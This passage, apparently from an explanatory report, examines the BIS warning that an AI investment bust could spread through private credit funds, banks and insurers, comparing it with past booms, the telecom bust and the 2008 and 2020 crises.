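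The chain of events that the BIS warned of starts with disappointing returns on AI, so it involves only the loans to neoclouds, contractors and other AI suppliers. Loans to software firms might even become safer if AI disappoints, since the firms' customers would have less reason to leave. The two kinds of loan are easy to confuse because the BIS discusses them in the same part of its June report.

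A fund that lends to both AI suppliers and software firms is partly hedged. Suppose loans to AI suppliers make up 5% of its portfolio and loans to software firms make up 20%. If AI disappoints and the fund loses 30% of what it lent to suppliers, it loses 1.5% of its portfolio. If AI succeeds and the fund loses 15% of what it lent to software firms, it loses 3%.

The fund could also lose on its loans to both software firms and data centres. If an AI model can replace a $50 software subscription for $2 a month, the software firm loses its customer, and the $2 may not cover the data centre's costs. The price cuts of 2026 make this a realistic danger. In the example, the fund would lose 4.5%. Higher interest rates could also hurt both kinds of borrower.

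Losses on loans to software companies could help start an AI bust. A fund that has taken such losses, or whose investors are withdrawing their money because they fear them, may have no money to refinance a neocloud. The neocloud could then run into trouble even while demand for computing power is still strong.

### Late payments and falling valuations

Missed payments were still not widespread by late 2026. Less than 1% of the BDCs' software loans were behind on payments at the end of 2025, a smaller share than for their other loans. In October 2026, KSL's *Private credit roundup* reported that Blue Owl Technology Finance, a BDC that specialises in technology, no longer expected to collect interest on software loans that made up 0.6% of its portfolio at cost. Those loans made up only 0.1% at current value, so the fund apparently expected to recover only a small part of the money it had lent.

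Missed payments are a late sign of trouble, because some loans let the borrower add interest to its debt instead of paying it in cash. A company that owes $100 million at 10% and pays no cash for three years ends up owing about $133 million without ever missing a payment. Lenders can also give borrowers more time to pay. Catenaa's *Private Credit's $3T Reckoning Has Begun* (2026) put the default rate for private credit below 2% in March, but near 5% on an adjusted measure. Such measures usually also count companies that avoided default only because their lenders changed the terms.

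Valuations had fallen more clearly. The Blackstone Private Credit Fund (BCRED) is the largest private credit fund open to small investors. It recorded $1.85 billion of net unrealised losses in the first half of 2026, according to CRE Daily's *BCRED Holds 5% Repurchase Cap as Requests Hit $4.3B*. That was more than three times its loss for all of 2025. Its value per share fell by 4.6%, and it cut its monthly payout for the second time in nine months. The rating agency KBRA (2026) also said the sector's problems were becoming more evident in the results of the 35 BDCs it rates.

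Managers estimate these values themselves, and stock investors seem to think the estimates are too high. Listed BDCs traded about 17% below the stated value of their assets after debt, according to CAIA's *Chronicles of an Allocator*. If a BDC has as much debt as equity, a 17% discount on its shares corresponds to about 8.5% on its loans. Some of the discount may reflect high fees or weak demand for the shares rather than expected loan losses.

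The evidence on whether investors single out software is mixed. The BIS's March analysis found that the shares of BDCs with many software loans had done about 5 percentage points worse since October 2025 than those of BDCs with few. In July, Avalos and colleagues found that both groups traded at similar prices relative to their dividends, but they sorted the BDCs by their software lending in 2020, so they may have misclassified funds that moved into software later.

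The most difficult period for software loans may come when they fall due. Blue Owl's managers told analysts that refinancing could become a bigger risk around 2028. The managers expected strong borrowers to get more time on stricter terms, while some weaker ones might have to sell themselves or hand ownership to their lenders.

### How much a fund can lose

BDCs borrow much less than banks relative to their capital. US law generally limits a BDC's debt to twice its equity, and most stay well below the limit. Suppose a BDC funds $100 million of loans with $50 million of debt and $50 million of equity, and $21 million of the loans are to software firms. If a third of the software loans defaulted and the BDC recovered half of what it was owed on them, it would lose $3.5 million. Even if every software loan became worthless, the BDC would still have $29 million of equity, and its debt would be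 within the legal limit. Its shareholders would have lost over 40% of their money, but its lenders would have lost nothing.

Most BDC loans are also senior and secured, so the BDC has a claim on the borrower's assets and priority over other creditors. In the wider PitchBook sample, however, lenders had collateral for fewer than half of the loans. Collateral may be worth little when the borrower is a software firm, because its main assets, its code and its customers, lose value for the same reason that the firm can't repay.

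Most private credit funds lock up their investors' money for about four to eight years, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. Investors in a listed BDC can leave only by selling their shares to someone else, which takes no cash from the fund. Mass withdrawals are therefore mainly a danger for non-traded BDCs, which have no public market for their shares, so investors rely on the fund to buy them back. Non-traded BDCs held roughly a quarter of the BDCs' software loans.

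### Withdrawals from funds open to small investors

A non-traded BDC typically offers to buy back up to 5% of its shares each quarter. If investors ask to sell more, it can divide the 5% among them in proportion to their requests. Morningstar pointed out that, because of the cap, the fund's managers don't need to worry about forced sales.

Several funds nevertheless paid more than 5% when requests first surged. Palmisano reported that Blue Owl Technology Income raised its cap to 19% for the last quarter of 2025 and bought back about 15.4% of its net assets. Ares Strategic Income also exceeded 5% in that quarter, according to the trade publication AltsWire.

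BCRED did the same in March 2026. Its investors wanted to redeem 7.9% of its shares, worth around $3.8 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone Private Credit Fund Hit by Record Redemptions* (2026). The fund raised its offer to 7%, the most it could offer without changing the terms, according to the credit news service 9fin. Blackstone and its employees put in about $400 million to cover the rest. BCRED also had $8 billion of liquidity and had just received $2 billion from new investors, so it could pay without a fire sale.

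Paying everyone in full didn't calm investors. They asked BCRED for about $4.5 billion in the next quarter, and this time it kept to its cap, as BNN Bloomberg's *Blackstone private credit fund caps withdrawals as redemption requests surge* (2026) reported. But limiting withdrawals can also lead to more requests. When a Blackstone property fund did so in November 2022, bad press followed and more investors asked to leave in December. Managers therefore have reason to pay more than they must while they have the cash, even though this leaves less for the next quarter.

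According to TBPN Digest, Blue Owl sold $1.4 billion of private loans, stopped quarterly redemptions at one of its funds and tied future payouts to asset sales.

Investors in these funds asked to redeem $13.9 billion in the first quarter and received $7.4 billion, according to Nicholson's *NAV BDCs Deliver Record $7.4B in Q1 Liquidity*, which uses figures from the investment bank Robert A. Stanger & Co. In the third quarter, they asked to redeem $13.8 billion from the 19 funds that had reported by early October and received only about 40% of it, according to *KKR's K-FITS Met All Redemption Requests* (2026). The third-quarter requests equaled 11.5% of the funds' net assets, down from 12.7% in the second quarter.

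The pressure varied widely between funds:

| Fund | Shares investors wanted to redeem, Q3 2026 | Part of requests that a 5% cap covers |
|---|---|---|
| GS Credit (Goldman Sachs) | 2% | 100% |
| K-FITS (KKR) | 5.06% | 99% |
| BCRED (Blackstone) | about 10% | about 50% |
| Blue Owl Credit Income | 16.8% | 30% |
| Blue Owl Technology Income | 39% | 13% |

K-FITS chose to exceed its cap slightly and pay everyone. The highest figure came from a technology fund, which fits the finding by Wang, an analyst at the research firm Octus, that software exposure was the top driver of redemptions. So investors seem to have withdrawn money because they feared that AI would succeed rather than disappoint. The withdrawals of 2026 show how these funds behave under pressure, but they are not evidence that the chain of events the BIS warned of had begun.

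Requests also overstate how many investors want to leave, because those who receive only part of their money can ask again. Suppose holders of 20% of a fund want to leave, nobody else does, and the fund buys back 5% of its shares each quarter. Requests would be about 20% of shares in the first quarter, then 16%, 11%, 7% and 2%. They would add up to more than half the fund, although holders of only a fifth wanted to leave. Some investors may also ask for twice what they need if they expect to receive half.

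Blue Owl said most of its third-quarter requests were repeats of this kind. BCRED said the same of a considerable part of its fourth-quarter requests, according to 金融界's *黑石私募信贷基金第四季度回购申请预估37亿美元 环比降13%* (2026). BCRED's total requests for the quarter fell 13% to an estimated $3.7 billion, or about 9% of its shares, and it planned to meet about 55% of them. 中金在线's *黑石旗下750亿美元私人信用基金赎回请求回落 新份额销售依然滞后* (2026) described the decline as a sign that pressure on the industry was easing, though sales of new shares remained weak.

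Even capped withdrawals can strain a fund if they last long enough. Suppose a BDC with equal debt and equity attracts no new investors and borrows all the money for redemptions of 5% each quarter. After two years its debt would be about twice its equity, which is the legal limit. A real BDC can also use loan repayments, but Avalos and colleagues cite research showing that cash and repayments usually don't cover repeated 5% redemptions. In September some analysts expected high withdrawals to continue into early 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026).

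In Australia, Metrics Credit Partners stopped redemptions from some of its funds after its auditor refused to approve the accounts of three listed ones. The dispute was over the value of commercial property investments, so it had little to do with AI, but it shows how doubts about private valuations can leave investors unable to withdraw their money.

### Credit lines from banks

Banks lend to private credit funds, which then lend the money to companies. A fund may also draw on a bank credit line to pay departing investors. In June, the BIS called banks' exposure to these funds "growing and opaque" but gave no amount.

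Published estimates of US bank lending to private credit differ considerably. José Berrospide, Fang Cai and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found in *Bank Lending to Private Credit* (2025) that large US banks had committed about $95 billion to private credit funds and BDCs by the end of 2024. The rating agency Moody's, which covered a wider range of banks and borrowers, put US bank loans to private credit providers at about $300 billion in mid-2025. Even the higher figure is only 2% to 3% of all US bank loans, and much of this money is unrelated to AI.

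Banks also have some protection against a fund's losses. If a bank has lent a fund 50 and has a claim on loans worth 100, those loans have to lose half their value before the bank loses anything. But the bank might reduce the credit line or ask for more collateral long before that. A fund facing withdrawals at the same time would then have to sell loans or stop making new ones, which could hurt its borrowers even though the bank is safe.

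Some banks are also connected to AI through the vehicles that own data centres. In a March study of these vehicles, BIS staff wrote that banks support them with funding lines, again without giving an amount. A bank could therefore face requests for cash from a data centre vehicle and a private credit fund at the same time, even if its exposure to each looked small.

### Insurers' holdings

Life insurers buy long-term debt because they have to pay annuities and other benefits many years from now. Moody's estimated that private credit made up about a third of North American life insurers' investments in 2024, using a broad definition that covers much more than loans to mid-sized companies. There is no public figure for how much of this private credit depends on AI, but BIS officials said in March that off-balance-sheet data centre debt was increasing insurers' exposure to the hyperscalers,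 Bloomberg Law reported.

An insurer is less likely than a non-traded BDC to face a sudden demand for cash, because customers usually pay a penalty to end an annuity early. So it can often hold a troubled bond until the borrower recovers. But regulators require insurers to hold more capital against riskier debt. If rating agencies downgraded a data centre bond from A+ to junk, an insurer would need several times as much capital for it, and might sell the bond or buy less new debt.

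The BIS was also concerned about "overlapping ties" between banks, insurers and private credit funds. Some fund managers own insurers, as Apollo does with the annuity provider Athene. An insurer may therefore hold loans that its parent company arranged, while a bank lends to one of the parent's funds. A loss on one large borrower could affect the insurer, the bank and the fund, and outsiders would struggle to work out how much each had lost.

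### Credit for smaller companies

When a fund shrinks, its borrowers may lose a source of credit even if they have no connection to AI. For example, a chain of clinics whose five-year loan falls due has to refinance it. If its old lender has no money, the chain must find another fund or a bank willing to lend, perhaps at a higher rate.

Withdrawals reduce lending by more than the amount investors take out, because funds also lend borrowed money. A BDC with equal debt and equity has to shrink its loans by $2 for every $1 it pays out to keep that ratio. Non-traded BDCs paid investors nearly $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. They raised $2 billion, 82% less than a year earlier, according to IREI's *Non-Listed BDC fundraising falls to lowest quarterly level since 2020* (2026). At that ratio, the net outflow of $3.9 billion would reduce their capacity to lend by about $7.8 billion.

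That is about 1.4% of all BDC assets in one quarter. If it continued for a year, the reduction would be about $31 billion. Private credit loans total around $2.5 trillion and have an average term of nearly five years, so about $500 billion fall due each year. The $31 billion would be about 6% of that. Weaker companies could find it harder to refinance, but funds with locked-in money could replace much of the lost lending. The outflow may also be smaller. AltsWire reported Stanger figures for a broader group of funds that put it at roughly $1 billion from January to May.

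An AI bust could cause a much larger reduction in lending if it led several kinds of lender to pull back at once. Small investors might withdraw money from private credit funds, banks might cut those funds' credit lines, and insurers might buy less new debt. Smaller companies would have few alternatives, because most can't sell bonds to the public.

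## What followed earlier investment booms

The BIS supported its warning with four earlier booms: American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the internet in the late 1990s. In each case, it wrote, investment eventually reversed, "inducing economy-wide recessions". Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* quoted this claim without testing it. Hard times followed all four booms, but the internet boom is the only one after which falling investment in the new technology clearly led the economy into recession.

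### What Graph 11.C measures

Graph 11.C plots investment as a multiple of its level in the low year before each boom, so it compares how fast the booms grew, not how much they mattered to their economies.

The five lines also track very different things:

| Boom | What the line tracks | Starting year |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | US spending on canal construction | 1835 |
| Railways | All investment in Great Britain, adjusted for inflation | 1843 |
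| 1920s | All private fixed investment in the United States | 1921 |
| Dotcom | US private investment in information technology equipment and software | 1995 |
| AI | Capex of the hyperscalers | 2023 |

The line for the railway boom includes investment in houses, ships and factories, which makes the boom look gentler than it was. The line for the 1920s has a similar problem, and it also starts at the bottom of a severe recession, so part of its rise is ordinary recovery.

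If the BIS had plotted the AI boom the way it plotted the 1920s, its chart would have shown investment growing little faster than the economy. McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* found that US data centre investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's launch, while total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP. Other kinds of investment had shrunk. Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) found that private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

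### Did the four reversals cause recessions?

State governments, rather than companies, did much of the borrowing for American canals. A banking panic struck in May 1837, but the states went on borrowing and building for another two years, so a fall in canal spending can't explain it. John Wallis argued in *What Caused the Crisis of 1839?* (2001) that the second crisis, in 1839, grew out of the states' spending on canals, railways and banks. Eight states and the Territory of Florida defaulted soon afterwards.

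It is less clear that the economy shrank. Peter Temin calculated in *The Jacksonian Economy* (1969) that between 1839 and 1843 investment fell by 23% and prices by 42%, but real output rose by 16%. These figures are rough because nobody compiled national accounts at the time. The damage to credit is clearer. In 1842 the federal government, which had not defaulted, tried to borrow in Europe and found no willing lenders. This closely resembles the last step in the chain the BIS describes, in which sound borrowers suffer because others default.

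British railway shares peaked in 1845, but construction didn't peak until 1847, when it reached about 7% of national income. A financial crisis broke out that year. Poor harvests had forced Britain to import grain and pay for it in gold, and many grain merchants failed when prices fell again. The railway boom probably contributed, because investors had bought shares for a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments, which the railways were collecting just as cash became scarce. Railway spending was still at its peak, so a decline in it can't have started the crisis, but construction fell afterwards, which likely prolonged the slump.

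Railway shareholders had lost about two thirds of their money by 1850. Lenders did much better, because the law generally limited a railway's borrowing to a third of its share capital. The mania of the 1840s therefore ended in a huge investment bust with fairly few bad loans, unlike the railway bust of the 1860s that The Economist described.

The third precedent ended in the Great Depression, which few economists blame on electrification. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963) that the Federal Reserve turned a recession into a depression by letting the money supply shrink by about a third as banks failed. Ben Bernanke added in *Nonmonetary Effects of the Financial Crisis in the Propagation of the Great Depression* (1983) that the failures also cut off credit to borrowers whom no other bank knew well.

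Christina Romer's explanation is closer to the BIS's concern about share prices. In *The Great Crash and the Onset of the Great Depression* (1990), she argued that the crash made households so unsure of their future income that they put off buying cars and other durable goods. The dates of the electrification boom are also open to dispute. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) dates it from 1905 to 1925, which would mean it ended four years before the crash.

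The dotcom boom fits the BIS's account best. Companies cut their spending on technology from late 2000, and a recession followed from March to November 2001. It was one of the mildest on record, and US output still grew by about 1% in 2001. The Federal Reserve had also raised its interest rate to 6.5% by May 2000, so disappointment with the internet wasn't the only cause.

### How the AI boom compares in size

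In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues compared the AI boom with six earlier ones: the dotcom boom, Japanese commercial property in the 1980s, mining in Australia and oil in Canada in the 2000s, and two American oil booms. Only the dotcom boom is also on the BIS's list of four. On average, growth was more than 1 percentage point lower in the year after a boom than during it.

This measure probably overstates the harm from a bust. An economy usually grows faster than normal during a boom, so growth slows when the boom ends even if nothing goes wrong. If growth averages 3.5% during a boom and 2.5% in ordinary times, a return to normal counts as a slowdown of 1 percentage point. The measure also includes the effects of other events. The American oil boom of the 1970s ended in 1981, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation with interest rates of nearly 20%, and a deep recession would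 have been likely even without an oil bust.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that AI investment was about 1% of US GDP in mid-2025, half the rise in investment during the dotcom boom. It has since grown a great deal, and Furman puts spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, in the third quarter of 2026.

The rise from 1% to 2.5% exaggerates the change, because Furman's total includes ordinary computers that companies would have bought anyway. Furman also estimated that this spending exceeded its 2015–22 trend by 1.3% of GDP, and that the excess was on course to reach 1.6% by the end of the year. If the dotcom rise was about 2% of GDP, as the January comparison implies, AI investment has gone from half of that to about two thirds, and could soon reach four fifths. These fractions are rough because, unlike Furman's, the dotcom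 figure includes software.

The boom was still accelerating in the autumn. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that US investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter.

In a September draft, Van Nieuwerburgh projected much higher spending on the US buildout, averaging 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. By his estimates, railroads averaged 2.4% between 1865 and 1890, interstate highways 1.6%, electrification 1.1% and telecom networks 0.8%. The AI projection assumes that developers complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, which shortages of power and chips could easily prevent.

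Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate an end to the boom in which AI shares also lose their gains. US growth fell by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, "nothing resembling a recession". The effect is small mostly because the United States imports about three quarters of the equipment and construction involved, so foreign suppliers would lose about $75 billion of every $100 billion in cancelled purchases. US output figures would therefore understate the harm to chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea.

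The model is roughly symmetric, so a bust does little more than reverse the effects of the boom. Bankruptcies and frightened lenders break that symmetry, because a default in a bust has no counterpart in a boom. Furman's result is best read as an estimate of what a bust would cost if credit markets stayed calm.

### The telecom bust of 2000–02

The telecom part of the dotcom boom is the closest precedent for the chain of events the BIS describes, because companies borrowed heavily and built a network well ahead of demand, and suppliers financed their customers.

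*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the telecom boom from 1997 and traces it to new technology and new regulation. A 1996 law had opened local telephone markets to competition. Forecasts of demand became very uncertain and turned out to be badly wrong.

One widely repeated claim was that internet traffic doubled every hundred days, which would have meant about 2,000-fold growth in three years. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year, or growing eightfold in three years. Demand was growing extremely fast, but the companies still built far too much. According to *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a private research note, US investment in communications equipment, adjusted for inflation, rose from $62 billion in 1996 to more than $135 billion in 2000.

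Telecom companies borrowed much of this money. Their share of new US junk bonds rose from about 15% in 1997 to nearly half by 2000, the same note reports. Noam (2006) puts the industry's debt at more than $1 trillion worldwide.

Equipment makers also offered vendor financing, which means lending customers the money to buy their equipment. Lucent had promised $8.1 billion of such loans, Nortel $3.1 billion and Cisco $2.4 billion. If a supplier lends a phone company $100 million to buy its equipment, it reports a $100 million sale. But if the phone company fails and repays only $20 million, the supplier loses $80 million and any future orders from that customer. In today's circular deals, suppliers mostly buy shares in their customers instead of lending to them.

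The phone company Winstar, for example, depended on Lucent's loans to keep building its network. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend more, and Winstar missed an interest payment and filed for bankruptcy within days.

Many other young phone companies also didn't yet earn enough to pay interest and needed new loans to finish their networks, so they failed soon after investors stopped lending. Competition hurt those that survived. *The Capex Cycle* cites estimates that the price of long-distance capacity fell by about 90% because so much fibre lay unused.

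Capital investment in the industry fell by half, according to Noam, and equipment manufacturing collapsed. Nortel's revenue fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to under $11 billion in 2002. Its decline illustrates the link the BIS describes between falling capex and struggling suppliers, although Nortel didn't file for bankruptcy until 2009. A large supplier with cash and businesses to sell could survive for years after its customers stopped buying.

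Two of the largest failures came in 2002. Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom filed in July with $41 billion of debt, in what was then the largest US bankruptcy. WorldCom's bonds had been investment grade until May. The company had also hidden its losses by recording more than $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investment. Fraud made the bust more sudden and damaged trust in other companies' accounts, so telecom losses alone might have frightened lenders less.

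### What lenders lost

Edward Altman, Brooks Brady and colleagues reported in *The Link between Default and Recovery Rates* (2005) that issuers defaulted on 9.8% of US junk bonds in 2001 and 12.8% in 2002, measured by the amount owed. Shortly after default, the bonds traded at about 25 cents on the dollar. These figures cover all industries, but telecom companies accounted for much of the debt.

Under the break-even formula from the BIS example, a default rate of 12.8% and a recovery rate of 25% give a one-year loss of 9.6% of the money lent. At the more usual recovery rate of 40%, the loss would have been 7.7%. Altman and colleagues found that recoveries generally fall when defaults rise, so a lender that estimates the two separately will underestimate its losses in a bust.

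Between 2000 and 2004, US companies sold foreign buyers more than $30 billion of telecom infrastructure abroad for about $4 billion, according to an OECD estimate cited by Caslon. That is about 13 cents on the dollar. This measures the networks' sale price, not how much lenders recovered, but it fits the theory of fire sales. Unlike AI chips, the cables the buyers got would last for decades.

Credit also became more expensive for companies outside telecom. In a Federal Reserve survey in January 2001, about 60% of US banks said they had tightened their standards for loans to larger companies. The average spread on junk bonds rose above 10 percentage points in October 2002. Telecom was only part of the reason, since the economy was weak and Enron's collapse had already made investors suspicious.

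### Why the banks survived

Some banks were hit hard. JPMorgan Chase's profit fell to $40 million in the third quarter of 2002, from $449 million a year earlier, partly because of bad loans to telecom and cable companies. But US commercial banks as a group earned a record profit of about $90 billion that year, and only 11 insured banks failed.

The main reason is that other investors had taken most of the risk. Shareholders lost the most. Telecom stocks fell by $4 trillion, according to Noam. Mutual funds, insurers and pension funds held most of the bonds. Banks had also sold parts of their telecom loans or insured them with credit default swaps. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, credited this spreading of risk in his November 2002 speech *International Financial Risk Management*.

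The Federal Reserve also helped by cutting its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. Mortgages became cheaper, house prices kept rising and households kept spending, so banks could offset their losses on corporate loans with profits on consumer loans. Cuts that large would be harder to make in an AI bust if inflation remained above target, as it was in late 2026.

Among today's borrowers, neoclouds look much more like Winstar than the big hyperscalers do. Withdrawals from private credit funds can also reduce lending directly, whereas investors who sold telecom bonds in 2001 took no cash from the companies that issued them.

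### Booms that are missing from the list

The BIS chose four booms that it knew had ended badly, so we can learn little from them about how often booms end that way. If 8 of 20 large technology booms had led to recessions, the true rate would be 40%, but a list of the four most famous busts would give a rate of 100%.

A recession will often start soon after a boom ends, even if the boom was harmless. The United States had 12 recessions between 1946 and 2020, about one every six years. If they came at random, one would start within three years of the end of any given boom nearly 40% of the time. For example, Van Nieuwerburgh dates the interstate highway boom from 1956 to 1973. A recession began in November 1973, but economists usually blame it on the oil embargo, not on the end of the highway boom.

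Two of the booms that Aldasoro and colleagues examined ended without a recession. Australia's economy kept growing when its huge mining boom ended. The American shale boom ended when oil prices collapsed in 2014. More than 100 North American oil and gas producers, many of them financed with junk bonds, went bankrupt over the next two years. The US economy still grew by nearly 3% in 2015 and a little under 2% in 2016. Cheaper fuel helped households, much as cheaper AI would help its users.

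The BIS's list leaves out one of the worst busts, as well as booms that ended quietly. In Fortune (2026), the historian Liaquat Ahamed compared the AI boom with the American railroad boom that ended in the crash of 1873. Kay Giesecke, Francis Longstaff and colleagues found in *Corporate Bond Default Risk* (2011) that companies defaulted on 36% of all US corporate bonds between 1873 and 1875, mostly because of the railroads.

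In *Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Default Crises* (2014), Giesecke and colleagues compared waves of corporate bond defaults in the United States with banking crises from 1866 to 2010. In several of these waves, companies defaulted on 20–50% of all corporate bonds, but the economy suffered far less than in banking crises. These results make banks' credit lines to private credit funds and data centre vehicles a greater concern than the bonds hyperscalers have sold to insurers and pension funds. However, the record ends in 2010, when private credit was still a small market, so it can't show whether losses at private credit funds would do as little damage as losses on bonds.

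## The comparison with the 2008 financial crisis

The BIS wrote that share prices and corporate credit rarely fall sharply at the same time, but that they did in the financial crisis of 2008 and the "dash for cash" of March 2020. It said that an AI bust or a rise in interest rates could now cause a repricing of risk that might prove "similarly disruptive", because lending to companies could freeze.

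The BIS's word "similarly" refers to both 2008 and March 2020, which were very different episodes. The US recession around the 2008 crisis lasted 18 months, and the one in 2020 lasted two. The average spread on US junk bonds peaked at nearly 22 percentage points in December 2008, but at about 11 in March 2020. The BIS's comparison could therefore mean anything from a few weeks of severe stress to a crisis that takes years to repair. The BIS considers a freeze like that of 2008 possible, but it did not forecast a crisis of the same size.

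### How the press changed the comparison

Constantin wrote in a headline on the day of publication that the damage to credit markets from an AI bust could match that of the 2008 crisis. The article quotes both of the BIS's triggers, but the headline leaves out one of them, higher interest rates. Neither the headline nor the article mentions March 2020.

Chinese coverage went further. Wallstreetcn, a financial news site, called the risk a "credit tsunami" on the level of 2008. 金融界 wrote more cautiously that the damage might rival the 2008 crisis. Both kept the interest rate trigger but left out March 2020. 新浪网 warned in the headline of *BIS重磅预警AI泡沫风险 三大隐患或重演08年金融危机* (2026) that three hidden dangers could bring a repeat of 2008. These dangers are AI, inflation and public finances, so the comparison extends well beyond corporate credit.

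The biggest change came in Cyber Daily's *Bankers warn of central market crash thanks to AI boom* (2026), which reported that debt-fuelled investment in data centres could lead to "a global financial crisis not unlike that of 2008". The BIS text uses the financial crisis as a past example and describes a corporate credit freeze as the possible outcome. Cyber Daily made a similar crisis the possible outcome and didn't mention March 2020 or interest rates. The phrase "cascading defaults" isn't in Constantin's or Cyber Daily's article, so it probably came from later summaries.

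Several large news organisations didn't mention 2008. Jones's Reuters report, *BIS says debt, AI boom and fragilities raise global risks*, and Axios both compared AI with earlier cycles of overinvestment. Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) warned of an extended investment bust. Crosman (2026) put an alarming headline, *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns*, above a summary about canals, railways and the dotcom boom.

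Most of these reports used "could" or "may", but the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, says the BIS sees a boom "headed for a reckoning". The article itself is more careful and notes that the BIS stopped short of calling AI a bubble.

The BIS did little to promote the comparison. Its press release doesn't mention 2008. When Hernández de Cos presented the AI risks in his speech, he said that a repricing of credit risk "could tighten financial conditions significantly", without naming a precedent.

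### Two extreme months in Graph 14.A

As evidence of a link between shares and credit, the BIS plots monthly S&P 500 returns against changes in corporate bond spreads since 1997 (Graph 14.A). The only months it labels are October 2008, when the index fell 17%, and March 2020, when the index fell 12.5%.

Two extreme months can strongly affect a correlation. If shares and spreads were unrelated over 351 months, with standard deviations of 4% and 30 basis points respectively, adding two months in which shares fell 15% and spreads rose 400 basis points would produce a correlation of about −0.2.

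The real link between share prices and credit spreads almost certainly doesn't depend on two months alone. Merton's model predicts that spreads rise when shares fall in ordinary months too, because both depend on the value of the same companies. But companies can still borrow in ordinary months, so those months are little help in predicting when a market will freeze. The graph shows only two freezes, far too few to estimate how likely one is after a crash of a given size.

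In the BIS's account, falling shares make lenders more cautious. Its two precedents, 2008 and 2020, are poor evidence that trouble spreads in that direction, because neither began with overpriced shares. Credit markets were already in trouble by August 2007, two months before the S&P 500 peaked, and in 2020 a pandemic hit shares and bonds together.

Crashes that began in the stock market have been milder. The S&P 500 fell 22% in October 1987, before the graph begins, but the US economy kept growing. After the dotcom boom, the index fell 49% over two and a half years. The graph would show a slow bust like that as many moderately bad months, so it could also understate damage that builds up gradually.

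### How mortgage losses became a banking crisis

In the years before 2008, American lenders gave home loans to many people who could keep paying only if house prices rose. Banks bundled the loans into bonds, sold some and kept others. When house prices fell, many borrowers defaulted. According to *A fresh financial crisis may be coming*, funds run by Bear Stearns, BNP Paribas and other banks froze withdrawals or closed in 2007, and eventually banks stopped lending even to one another.

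Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve at the time, told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010 that losses on subprime mortgages, the riskiest kind, were not large enough on their own to explain the crisis. The losses did so much harm because of how investors had financed their mortgage bonds. The commission found that the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of equity and $383.6 billion of liabilities at the end of 2007, so a 3% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its shareholders. It was also borrowing up to $70 billion overnight from lenders who could ask for their money back the next morning.

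A bank like this can fail before it has lost much on mortgages. Say it owns bonds worth 100 and has borrowed 97 against them overnight. Its lenders become nervous and will lend only 90 against bonds worth 100. With equity of 3 and a required margin of 10%, the bank can hold bonds worth only 30. It has to sell the other 70, even if every homeowner has paid on time. When many banks sell at once, the price falls and uses up the little equity they have.

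Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick found in *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (2012) that the average repo margin on several kinds of bond rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008.

Ordinary companies lost access to credit after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that investors treated like a bank account, had put a little over 1% of its money into Lehman's debt. Its investors rushed to withdraw, and the run spread to similar funds. These funds bought much of the short-term debt that industrial companies sell to cover wages and supplies, so companies with no connection to mortgages struggled to raise cash.

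Banks also cut lending. Victoria Ivashina and David Scharfstein found in *Bank Lending During the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2010) that new loans to large companies fell by 47% in a single quarter. Smaller companies had fewer alternatives to bank loans. In *The Employment Effects of Credit Market Disruptions* (2014), Gabriel Chodorow-Reich estimated that the loss of credit explained between a third and a half of the jobs lost at small and medium-sized companies in his sample in the year after Lehman failed. Companies that had borrowed from healthier banks cut fewer jobs, which is strong evidence that a lender's mistakes can harm its borrowers.

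### How central banks ended the panic of March 2020

In March 2020 businesses closed and almost everyone wanted cash at the same time. Investors sold what they thought they could sell easily, including US government bonds, which they normally buy in a panic. Valentin Haddad, Alan Moreira and Tyler Muir found in *When Selling Becomes Viral* (2021) that corporate bonds, especially the safer ones, became much cheaper than the price of default insurance on the same companies implied.

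A central bank is well placed to stop that kind of panic because it can create money. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to nearly zero and bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds in about four weeks. On 23 March it announced that it would also buy corporate bonds, and spreads began to fall at once. Most of the effect came from the announcement, since the Fed didn't make its first purchase until May and ended up buying only about $14 billion of bonds and bond funds.

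Banks also helped this time, because they had the money to lend when companies drew heavily on their credit lines in March 2020. Congress soon passed a relief package of about $2 trillion, which replaced lost income for many businesses and households.

An AI bust would be harder to stop with a promise of central bank support. If investors sold sound companies' bonds to raise cash, central banks could buy those bonds, as they did in 2020. But a neocloud that had lost its customers would still be unable to repay its loans. The Federal Reserve could supply cash to banks that lend to businesses outside AI, such as furniture makers. That might well prevent a wider credit freeze, although lenders to AI companies would take losses.

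### AI debt and mortgage debt

US households owed about $10.6 trillion on their homes at the end of 2007, or 73% of GDP. Subprime mortgages made up about $1.3 trillion of this, or 9% of GDP. There is no reliable total for AI debt. According to *BIS finansal sistemi uyardı* (Oral, 2026), Hernández de Cos said in September 2026 that AI investment could approach $4 trillion by 2030. If companies borrowed half of that, they would owe $2 trillion, about 6% of today's US GDP. That is a smaller share of GDP than subprime mortgages alone in 2007, and hyperscalers with large profits would owe much of it.

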